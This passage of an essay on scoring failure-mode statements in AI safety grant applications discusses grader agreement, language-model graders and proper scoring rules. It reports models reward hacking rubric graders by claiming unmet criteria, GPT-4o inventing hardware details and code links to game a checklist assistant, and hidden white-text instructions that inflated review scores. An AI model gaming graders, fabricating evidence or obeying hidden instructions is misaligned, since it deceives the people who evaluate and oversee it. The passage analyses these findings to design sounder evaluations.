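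### When the flaw is fatal

Organisers also have to decide whether the statement's score should count towards the proposal's total. Suppose a funder gives up to 60 points for the proposal and 40 for the statement. A sound proposal earns 48 points, and its author writes an average statement worth 20, for a total of 68. A second author proposes a probe that very probably detects only obedience to an instruction to lie. Reviewers give this proposal 30 points, but the author describes the flaw perfectly and gets all 40 points for the statement, so the flawed proposal wins by 70 to 68.

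If the statement were worth only 10 points and the proposal 90, the sound proposal would win 77 to 55, but authors would have less reason to write a good statement.

Reviewers may also go easy on a flaw once someone has admitted it. A commentary in Discover Magazine describes reviewers who recommend accepting a study they feel is seriously flawed, but make the authors list the flaw as a limitation. This is one writer's impression of peer review, but a scheme that gives points for admitting flaws could make the habit worse.

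The opposite mistake is to reject a proposal because its author was honest about a fatal flaw. Suppose one proposal has a 60 per cent chance of failing but would be worth 10 units if it worked, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Another has a 20 per cent chance of failing and would be worth 4 units, so its expected value is 3.2. A funder who rejects anything more likely than not to fail would turn down the better project. The second author's 20 per cent may also be low only because they didn't look hard for flaws.

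Scoring the two parts separately helps with both problems. Some reviewers would score the proposal without seeing the statement, and others would score the statement. A panel would then read both and decide what to fund. A high-scoring statement could earn a small prize, or the funder could set a pass mark for statements, but a high score would not make up for a weak proposal.

The panel should still take the flaw into account. It could consider whether the project would reveal the failure early, whether a narrower claim would still be useful, and whether competing proposals have the same weakness. If two weeks of work would show whether the probe misses unprompted lies, the funder could pay for those two weeks and then decide about the rest. If no planned test could reveal the flaw and the claim depends on its absence, it is reasonable to reject the proposal, however well the author described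 the flaw.

### How far experts agree

All of this assumes that different graders would give similar scores. The best evidence from AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, and it is fairly discouraging. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 research proposals that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote in response to 45 questions.

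Four researchers read the three proposals for each question. Working alone, each scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and checked how often the two people in the other pair shared it. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

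| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent, but this compares all judgements before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones afterwards. Agreement across all judgements did not improve. Strong-confidence judgements improved by 9 points and were the only group that clearly did better than chance, but they made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

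Discussion may still add something that averaging cannot. When Baig and colleagues averaged each strong-confidence score with the discussion partner's original score, agreement was 57 per cent, no better than before. Agreement was highest when the researcher was confident and the two proposals were at least two points apart. The final test set contains 92 such pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

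The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each batch of 15. A reader who commented on *TASTE* arrived at the same figure and doubted that it was enough for a considered opinion. At that rate, two graders for each of 100 proposals would need about 33 hours in total, which a funder could afford to double.

An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in another 21 per cent they disagreed about how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. Failure modes often concern how well a technique would generalise, so graders of failure statements will probably disagree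 about that too. It would therefore be better to ask graders whether the author gave a good reason for an estimate than whether they agree with it.

The study did not score proposals on candour about their weaknesses. The researchers scored the general direction, the approach and the overall quality on a scale from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They were instructed not to mark a proposal down for small, fixable problems such as using the wrong dataset, which is also good advice for grading failure modes. The model that wrote the proposals was instructed to prefer "when does X fail?" to "does X work?" and not to gloss over the hardest step. This may have made the proposals franker than usual, but nobody measured whether frankness affected their scores.

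Baig and colleagues tested existing models on these judgements rather than training a new one. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. When the models also saw examples of the researchers' scores and comments, they often relied on crude rules, such as favouring techniques a particular researcher liked.

Raters may agree more easily on narrower questions. In Xu and colleagues' study, two experts independently rated 50 limitations that AI models had written about research papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on the limitations' importance, 0.74 on their faithfulness to the papers and 0.72 on their soundness. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By a rough conversion, 68 per cent agreement between two options is a kappa of only 0.36. The comparison is loose, because the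 tasks were very different and this check used only two raters, but it supports asking about one failure mode at a time rather than asking for a general impression.

Cooper and colleagues also found that discussion brought raters closer together. Six people rated up to 52 critiques, then discussed their disagreements in seven or eight hours of meetings and some writing. Nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less on the scale from 0 to 1, and only three stayed large. This is a weaker test than the one in *TASTE*, because people who have just talked to each other tend to agree. But raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

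Vague critiques caused particular trouble because they sometimes hinted at a good objection without quite making it, and raters disagreed about how much credit to give. The same could happen with the probe. An expert who reads "may not generalise" might think of the signal moving during training and reward the author for the expert's own idea. Graders should copy out the words that earn each point, and give no point if they can't find any.

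Two graders could score each statement independently, discuss it for a few minutes, then revise their scores and state their confidence. A third could read the statements on which either is still unsure. The scores will still be too rough to rank applicants finely, so it would be more honest to use a pass mark or a few broad bands than a full ranking.

### Signs that authors are gaming the rubric

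Once authors know the six criteria, some will write statements that satisfy them without having thought about how the proposal could fail. No single sign proves that an author has done this, and most of the signs have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several applicants use almost the same wording | They use the same method or followed the same example | Whether the statement would fit a different proposal equally well |
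| The weaknesses never alter the plan | A test would cost too much | Whether the author explains why the risk is worth taking |
| The author has already fixed every failure mode | They looked early and did good work | Whether any unsolved failure mode remains |
| Nearly everyone gives the same probability | They rely on the same evidence | Whether authors can say what would make them raise it |
| A weakness in the application is missing from the final report | An experiment ruled it out | Whether the report includes that experiment |

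Weaknesses that authors have already fixed are especially hard to judge, because many authors who describe a fix, like some in *What Limits Us?*, are probably just being helpful. Organisers could let authors describe a fixed problem under "what we changed" but still ask for the worst remaining problem.

To catch weaknesses that researchers leave out of the final report, organisers need a list of them from before the results came in. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of adjusting models' activations, the researchers committed to a list of 21 threats before the paid stage of their experiments. They checked the finished paper against the list so that they could not quietly drop weaknesses the data had exposed. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal a threat nobody on the project wrote down. A funder that keeps the original application already has such a list and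 only has to compare it with the final report.

Organisers could test whether a cohort's failure statements are generic by asking graders to match them to their proposals. Each grader would get five proposals on similar topics and the five statements in random order, with the names removed. A grader who guesses will get one right on average. If graders do little better than that, the statements contain almost nothing specific to the projects. Nobody seems to have tried this with safety proposals.

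A high score is weak evidence that an applicant didn't cheat. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses a test that MATS gave to applicants to assess their research judgement. It lists 24 applicants as "Cheated", with an average final score of 64.24. The 55 applicants in the top tier averaged 64.38, so scores alone would not have been enough to tell the two groups apart. For a graded failure statement, organisers could call a random tenth of applicants and spend ten minutes asking how the failure would happen and what else they had considered. Someone who had copied a good answer would probably struggle with the second question.

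## Using a language model as the grader

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, the AI safety fellowship. If two graders had each spent ten minutes on every application, they would have needed more than 700 hours in total. The organisers instead used language models to do much of the early sorting by scoring applications against a rubric.

MATS (2026) reports that a model graded a screening test in its selection process. Models then scored the remaining applicants' materials on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. The top 600 or so went on to the research groups, which ranked them and made about 120 offers.

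In pairs of one applicant whom a research group ranked and one whom no group ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher combined score 82 per cent of the time. This figure overstates how well the scores matched the groups' choices, because applicants with low scores never reached the groups. Among applicants who did, the figure was 68 per cent. The cohort had only just started, so there were no mentors' ratings to compare the scores with. In earlier cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but barely predicted mentors' ratings.

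Self-criticism is harder to grade than technical ability in one way, because the text already lists weaknesses and its author benefits if the grader assumes the list is complete.

### Models repeat what authors admit

In *Are We There Yet?*, Rui Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers with stated limitations from ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o review each paper, then used the same model to split the reviews and the limitations sections into separate points and match them. The model rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10, and the researchers counted only ratings of 7 or more. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. Three open models also repeated the authors' limitations more than human reviewers did.

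For example, one paper acknowledged four weaknesses: reliance on one main benchmark, the omission of larger models, the use of fixed settings and an incomplete understanding of why its method worked. GPT-4o's review listed the same four.

Ye and colleagues point out that an author could exploit this by admitting that they had not tested a particular dataset, running the test during review, and having the answer ready when reviewers raised the criticism. An applicant for a safety grant could similarly disclose a small weakness that they had already planned how to fix.

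But the researchers showed only that the points overlap. They inferred that authors could steer a review, without editing any limitations sections to test this. Some of the difference may also arise because human reviewers saw no need to repeat what the authors had already conceded. A direct test would replace a serious admission with a trivial one and check whether the model still raised the serious weakness.

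These were also 2024 models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. In Guo's 2026 experiment, deleting stated limitations from papers had little effect on how newer models ranked the papers, but a model could give a paper the same rank while listing different weaknesses. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) still describes models given a single prompt as usually repeating the limitations a paper already states.

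More recent models also have trouble identifying the important parts of a document. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models draw most of their criticism from the appendix. Its comparison with human reviewers is rough because the human and AI reviews came from different papers and years. Still, if a scheme lets authors list minor limitations in an unscored appendix, organisers should remove that appendix before a model grades the statement.

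Anyone who uses a language model as the grader should accept researchers' statements only as plain text, because formatting can hide instructions to the model. When Ye and colleagues hid instructions in tiny white type at the end of papers, the average rating implied by GPT-4o's reviews rose from 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10.

### Invented answers on the NeurIPS checklist

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) studied how authors used an assistant that NeurIPS offered in 2024 to check their answers to its 15-question checklist. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the author's answer, a short justification and the paper, and returned comments and a score, which only the author saw.

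Authors used the assistant on 234 submissions. Of the 63 who completed surveys before and after, about 70 per cent found it useful and about 70 per cent planned to change their paper or their answers. They had expected more of it beforehand. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. Every author received feedback to improve at least eight of the 15 answers.

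Among the 35 respondents who described specific changes they would make, the most common change was to write better justifications on the checklist. At most two mentioned their discussion of limitations. The assistant seems to have helped more with completing the form than with self-criticism.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments without changing the papers. GPT-4o made three attempts at each justification and kept the highest-scoring one. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained invented details, including a description of hardware that was not in the paper and a placeholder link to code that did not exist, and the assistant gave these justifications full marks.

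The assistant could have compared the hardware description with the paper, but a safety proposal may come with nothing to compare it to. If the researcher proposing the lie-detecting probe writes "we tried this on a small model and the signal did not move", a grader that has only the application cannot check whether the test took place. Organisers should give credit for such a claim only if the researcher attaches results that a person can open.

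The assistant's scores were also unstable. When authors submitted the same paper twice and left their answer and justification for a question unchanged, the verdict on that question still changed 19 per cent of the time. Some may have edited the paper in between, but an organiser should run a model grader on each statement several times before relying on its score.

### Sounding unsure can cost points

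A good failure statement says how likely the failure is, so organisers need to know whether a model will mark authors down for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges of short factual answers. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident that" without changing the substance of the answer, and gave the judge the correct answer for comparison. The table shows how often each judge accepted answers that were in fact correct:

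| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Unsure phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4-turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the unsure answers. GPT-4o also got better at rejecting wrong answers when they sounded unsure, which suggests that unsure phrasing made it more likely to reject answers, right or wrong. Human judges were almost unaffected. Their accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3 per cent without an added phrase and 87.0 per cent with an unsure one.

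All five judge models are old, but the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a similar preference for confident writing in whole papers in 2026. Neither experiment tested numerical probabilities. Writing "I put the chance at 40 per cent" might not affect an author's score, or it might lower the score if the model treats it as a sign of a weak project. Organisers can test this by taking 20 old statements, changing only the probability to 10, 40 or 70 per cent, and grading all the copies. The scores for mechanism and conditions should stay the same across copies.

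Model graders may also favour polished writing. In *LLM-REVal*, AI reviewers raised their average score for a group of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model had polished 40 per cent of the text. Those reviewers were also biased against papers about limitations, and a grader with the same bias might mark down the frankest failure statements.

### What happens when a model trains against a rubric

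Applicants may see how graders respond to their writing once or twice a year. Language models in training can get that feedback thousands of times, so they show what people might eventually learn to do. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a second model grades them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical formula for the reward:

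*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *w* is the weight of each criterion, and *s* is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not. An answer that convinces the grader it meets a criterion therefore gets the same credit whether or not it does.

Models can learn to exploit the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric when they lacked the derivation or explanation it required. After 600 training steps, all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41 per cent of prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader.

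A human version of this would be an applicant who writes, "We have identified the mechanism, the conditions and an observable sign," and then gives none of them. Applicants don't need years of feedback to learn this, because anyone with the rubric can ask a language model to score a draft and rewrite it until it gets full marks, much as GPT-4o did with the NeurIPS checklist.

*OPD Before RL* made the grader quote the text that supports each score, then checked the quoted lines. Organisers can do the same with little effort, using a short program to confirm that each quotation appears in the statement. But a quotation can't show whether the mechanism it describes is real or invented.

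*Rubric Dropout* describes a way to measure the problem. Every 20 training steps, the researchers graded the same answers with the training grader and with a stronger model from a different family, then counted the criteria that the training grader marked as met but the stronger model rejected. A funder could regrade 50 statements this way each round. If the two graders disagreed more each year, applicants would probably be learning to please the usual grader. The stronger model also makes mistakes, so a person should read some of the statements they disagree on.

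In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders known biases to study how easily models discover and exploit them. Organisers can't safely use a deliberately biased grader on real applicants, but they can ask a model to write high-scoring statements for a proposal it has not seen. If those statements pass, the rubric is rewarding form.

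### Can a model find what the author left out?

If a grader could find a proposal's weaknesses itself, it could judge the author's candour by comparing its own list with the author's instead of relying on tone.

Xu and colleagues tested this ability by having GPT-4o plant weaknesses in language-processing papers, for example by removing an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. People checked that each change created a serious problem. The models being tested were given the aspect of the paper to examine and could list three weaknesses. GPT-4o found 52 per cent of the planted weaknesses, while people found 86 per cent. With related papers to read, GPT-4o found 64 per cent, and a system of several cooperating models found 78 per cent.

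The models' answers were also less specific. On a scale from 0 to 5 that gave no points for a miss, GPT-4o averaged 1.3 and people averaged 3.5.

Newer systems appear to do much better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had raised, it was correct 82 per cent of the time. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that the human panel criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. The human reviewers also missed many of the problems that the AI reviewers found.

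AI reviewers still have trouble telling which weaknesses matter most. The AAAI conference tried AI reviews on a large scale for its 2026 meeting, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy. But participants also found the AI reviews too long and thought the AI had difficulty prioritising issues by significance. A funder has to judge significance to decide whether an author has left out a serious weakness.

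All these tests used written-up research. A grader can spot a missing comparison by reading the paper. But to see that training could move a probe's signal, it has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Before using a model to grade safety proposals, organisers could plant a few serious flaws in old proposals and count how many the model finds.

### Comparing two lists for the probe

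For the lie-detecting probe, the comparison could work as follows:

1. Organisers remove the failure statement from the proposal, so the model cannot repeat it.
2. Several different models read the proposal and some related papers. Each assumes that the team finished the work and a developer relied on the probe, but the model kept lying, and explains why.
3. Another model merges the answers and keeps the few that would do most damage to the main claim.
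4. A model extracts the failure modes from the author's statement, quoting the words for each.
5. A model compares the lists, and counts two items as a match only if they describe the same mechanism.
6. A person reads the serious weaknesses that appear only on the models' list.

Suppose the author's statement says only that training could move the signal, and the models produce these four items:

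| Weakness on the models' list | In the author's statement? | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Training moves the signal to where the probe cannot read it | Yes | Nothing |
| Every recorded lie came from an instruction to lie | No | Ask the author about it |
| The probe may not work on other models | No | Ignore it, since no reason is given |
| The team has no simpler method to compare with | No | Dismiss it, because the proposal includes one |

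If the scheme deducted a point for every unmatched item, the author would lose three points but deserve to lose only one. Neither list mentions that false alarms might lead a developer to raise the threshold. The overlap between the lists can still give a rough idea of how much both have missed.

False accusations would be common. If 18 per cent of the models' extra points are wrong, as with the *Nature* papers, and errors are independent, an author who faces five extra points has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.82⁵) that at least one is wrong. With two points, the chance is about 33 per cent.

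Language models also make mistakes when extracting the author's list. Predoi (2026), in *Analysis of results in the ML research field*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract stated limitations from NeurIPS papers. The model found 124 of the 137 limitations that people had marked, but it also extracted 50 passages that they had not marked, often because it mistook future work for a limitation. A form with a separate box for future work should prevent many of these errors.

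The matching step could be too generous. "May not generalise to other settings" might match "every recorded lie came from an instruction to lie", because unprompted lying is another setting. The author would then get credit for a weakness they had never thought of.

Authors could also ask a language model for failure modes and copy its answer. Their list might then closely match the grader's, even if they had no ideas of their own. Using several models helps less than it might seem to, because pairs of AI reviewers in the *Nature* study made the same criticism 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. Matching the grader's list should therefore earn no points in itself.

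Using the models' list to choose questions for the author would be fairer. Organisers could send each shortlisted applicant up to two serious weaknesses that their statement left out, and allow a few days for a short reply. For example, the probe's author might point to the page that already answers one question, and admit that they had not considered unprompted lies. A human grader would then score the statement and reply together. At three minutes a reply, this would take about 30 hours for 600 shortlisted applicants.

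## Rewarding accuracy instead of the number of admissions

A flat bonus for admitting weaknesses pays as much for a trivial one as for a serious one. Organisers could instead ask authors to state how likely a failure is, have someone check later whether it happened, and pay according to how accurate the forecast was. A vague warning such as "may not generalise" would earn nothing, because nobody could check it.

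The mathematics is simple, but nobody seems to have paid AI safety researchers in this way for forecasts about their own proposals. The evidence on how people respond comes from laboratory experiments, conferences and clinical trials.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, isn't enough on its own. If 30 per cent of the failures in a cohort's statements eventually happen, an author who writes "30 per cent" next to every failure is calibrated, but a funder can't tell from this which failures to worry about.

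A proper scoring rule deals with both problems. Under this kind of payment formula, authors get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *q* be the probability the author reports, and let *x* be 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is (*q* − *x*)², and lower is better.

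Suppose the author believes the probability is *p*. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The author's report has no effect on the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the author does best by reporting *p*.

The author of the lie-detecting probe believes there is a 0.4 chance that training will move the signal to where the probe can't read it. These are the scores for three possible reports:

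| Report | Score if it fails | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An honest report gives the author the best expected score. Understating the probability of the failure as 0.1 worsens that score by 0.09, while rounding it up to 0.5 worsens it by only 0.01.

The Brier score also rewards authors who can tell likely failures from unlikely ones. In the cohort where 30 per cent of failures happen, writing "30 per cent" every time gives an average score of 0.21. An author who correctly gives half of the failures a 10 per cent chance and the other half a 50 per cent chance averages 0.17.

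### When honesty is too cheap to matter

The proof assumes that authors care only about the score. Suppose an organiser pays £500 minus £500 times the Brier score. The probe's author can expect £380 for honestly reporting 0.4 and £335 for reporting 0.1, so lying costs £45. If the author is also applying for a £100,000 grant, lying is profitable if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.045 percentage points.

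A forecasting prize large enough to match the grant would be expensive. Hiding the author's probability estimate from the people who decide on the grant would be cheaper. They could read the author's description of the failure mode, estimate the probability themselves, and see the author's estimate only after deciding. They would lose some useful information, but the author would have much less reason to distort the estimate.

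Even with no grant at stake, people don't always report what they believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told undergraduates the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. A rule based on the Brier score determined their chance of winning $8. Honestly reporting a probability of 80 per cent gave them an 84 per cent chance of winning. Reporting 70 per cent instead lowered that chance only to 83 per cent, and reporting 60 per cent lowered it to 80 per cent.

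Participants who saw how each report affected their chances often gave a number too close to 50 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), put the rate of false reports above 40 per cent and found that only 15 per cent of participants consistently told the truth. When the researchers left out the numbers showing these chances, false reports became much rarer and no longer leaned towards the middle. In another version of the experiment, participants' reports became less truthful as they learned about the payments from feedback after each round.

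Safety researchers may be more comfortable with probabilities than these students. But if they reacted the same way, they would overstate the probability of unlikely failures and understate that of near-certain ones. Organisers should therefore tell applicants that an honest answer gives the highest expected payment, and publish the formula so that anyone can check it. They should not print a table of payments beside the question.

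Organisers should also pay authors according to their scores instead of giving a prize to whoever scores best. On a single question with a true probability of 0.4, an author who dishonestly reports 0.1 scores better than one who honestly reports 0.4 whenever the failure doesn't happen, which is 60 per cent of the time. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, the dishonest author would score better only about 5 per cent of the time, but most applicants will make only a few forecasts. For the same reason, organisers shouldn't judge anyone's calibration from one application.

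### Failures that nobody sees in time

Many of the failures that matter most in AI safety won't be confirmed or ruled out before the grant ends. If a developer releases a model that passes every check but lies to its users, people may not find out for years, and an organiser can't hold back a payment that long.

The usual fix is to score forecasts of an earlier sign of the failure. For the probe, the author could forecast whether training against it will cut flagged answers by at least half while reducing false answers to questions the model can answer by less than a tenth. The team could settle this within months. The question should specify the model, the test set and a deadline to prevent disputes about the result.

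Authors who suspect they will lose money on a forecast might quietly drop the experiment. Organisers could therefore give the worst possible score, 1, to any forecast the author leaves unresolved without a good reason.

Finding informative signs takes some work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three skilled forecasters, to find questions whose answers would help people assess long-run risks. The resulting questions were more informative than comparable AI questions on forecasting platforms. A funder could interview each shortlisted author in a similar way.

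But even a well-chosen sign may provide little evidence about the distant failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes people who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with the median pair differing by 22.7 percentage points. One of the best questions in the study was expected to close only about 1.2 points of that gap when it resolved in 2030.

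A developer can learn much more about a probe from whether it survives a training run than anyone is likely to learn about the rest of the century from any one event before 2030. Still, a probe that survives on a small model could fail on a larger one. An author who correctly forecasts the result of the small experiment has earned the payment, but hasn't shown that the method is safe to rely on.

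### Authors who choose easy questions

If authors choose their own questions, paying them by the Brier score rewards them for forecasting the obvious. Lower scores are better, and the term *p*(1 − *p*) in the expected score is largest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when an event is almost certain. The probe's author could forecast a 99 per cent chance that the probe will miss at least one lie, and expect a score of 0.0099. The honest forecast about training is much more useful, but its expected score is 0.24.

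Organisers can set some of the questions themselves. Everyone proposing a probe might have to forecast the following:

- whether it will catch at least 80 per cent of unprompted lies in a new test set
- whether it will wrongly flag more than 1 per cent of honest answers in ordinary conversations
- whether training against it will reduce flags without reducing lies.

Organisers usually know less than the author about how a particular proposal could fail, so they should still let the author add one or two questions. They can make easy ones worthless by paying only for improvement over a baseline forecast, *b*, from people who haven't seen the author's number. The author then receives

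(*b* − *x*)² − (*q* − *x*)²

The author can't change the first term, so reporting honestly still maximizes the author's expected payment. For an honest author, that payment is (*b* − *p*)², where *b* is the author's probability and *p* is the panel's. If the panel gives the training failure a probability of 0.1 and the author believes 0.4, the expected payment is 0.09. If both give a probability of 0.99 to missing at least one lie, the expected payment is zero.

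This repair also has a weakness, because authors earn more when the panel is badly informed. The probe's author could leave a worrying early result out of the proposal and then profit from knowing it. For the questions the organiser sets, the average forecast of the other applicants would be a better baseline, since it doesn't depend on how much one author has revealed.

### Authors who can make the forecast come true

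Unlike weather forecasters, researchers who predict that their own experiment will fail can make it fail. The probe's author might choose a penalty so strong that the signal is almost sure to move, or run the experiment carelessly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

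Without that assumption, the proof that honest forecasts are optimal no longer holds. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that a proper scoring rule can give experts a reason to manipulate the outcome. The Brier score is best when the outcome is certain, so an author can get a perfect score by forecasting failure with certainty and then causing it. Forecasting success with certainty and achieving it earns the same score, but failure is usually easier to cause.

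In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied whether a better scoring rule could lead experts to make forecasts that still match their beliefs once the forecasts are made. They found that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome, a suitable rule can bring the expert's best report as close as desired to such a forecast. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. Organisers should therefore stick to yes-or-no questions and limit the author's influence on the outcome, for example by fixing the training settings in advance and having someone else run the test.

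They could also pay for success. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper on training language models, addresses a similar problem. Its method rewards a model both for a correct answer and for a good Brier score on its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers whether a model might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because it could then predict their wrongness perfectly. It shows that this doesn't pay under the combined reward. The same arithmetic works for a proposal. If an author gets 1 point for success and loses the Brier score, an honest author can expect

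(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)²

This reward rises as failure becomes less likely, so the author no longer gains from sabotaging the method. But it also gives the author a reason to make the method look successful, which is another reason to have someone else run the test.

Scoring forecasts can also penalise authors for preventing a failure they predicted, which a safety funder should want them to do. Suppose the probe's author gives the failure a 90 per cent chance and then finds a fix. If the failure would otherwise have happened, the fix raises the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.81, and at £500 a point the author loses £400 for improving the research. Organisers can avoid this by asking authors to forecast what would happen under the original plan and running that version as a comparison, or by letting authors replace their forecast when they change the plan.

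### How well researchers forecast their own work

The evidence suggests that researchers don't forecast their own failures very accurately. If they did, a scheme would only need to get them to say what they know.

In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked NeurIPS 2021 authors, shortly after the submission deadline, for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The survey reminded authors that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of submissions over the previous four years. The median of the 9,907 forecasts was 70 per cent, but the conference accepted only 25.8 per cent of papers.

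Authors' forecasts of their papers' chances of acceptance were quite accurate up to 35 per cent. Above that, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted, and more than 5 per cent of all forecasts put the chance at 100 per cent. Authors invited to review for the conference had an average Brier score of 0.36, and the more senior ones invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Someone who forecast 25 per cent for every paper would have done better, with a score of about 0.19.

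These authors were predicting reviewers' decisions, which depend partly on luck. In an experiment at the same conference, two independent committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers they both reviewed. Only about a quarter of eligible authors responded, and some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although the researchers had promised they wouldn't.

Clinical trials are a closer comparison, because the researchers make their forecasts before the results exist. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, obtained forecasts from the leaders of 740 newly registered trials, about one in six of those they had invited. They then waited for the outcomes:

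| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment worked on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruited enough patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| The trial finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

Anyone can get a Brier score of 0.25 by always answering "50 per cent". Trial leaders did no better than this when predicting whether the treatment would work, and much worse when predicting recruitment and timing. An applicant's assurance that a safety project will finish on time probably deserves little weight too.

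Still, the trial leaders knew something about which treatments would work, and they were better at telling good prospects from bad ones than at estimating the probability of success. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues didn't pay the trial leaders. Paying for accuracy might have helped, since Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid forecasts were better than unpaid ones. But a sincerely overconfident forecaster will report the wrong probability under any scoring rule. Organisers could give authors the failure rate of similar past projects, although NeurIPS authors had such a figure and largely ignored it. Regular feedback on old forecasts might work better. A funder can also discount optimistic forecasts when making decisions,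 as long as it scores the number the author gave.

### Ranking proposals instead of forecasting

If researchers are better at comparing their projects than at giving probabilities, organisers can ask them for a ranking instead. Even researchers who think all their work is excellent would then have to rank one project last.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposes the isotonic mechanism, which uses such rankings. An author who submits several papers to a conference ranks them from best to worst. The conference then adjusts the reviewers' scores to agree with the author's ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

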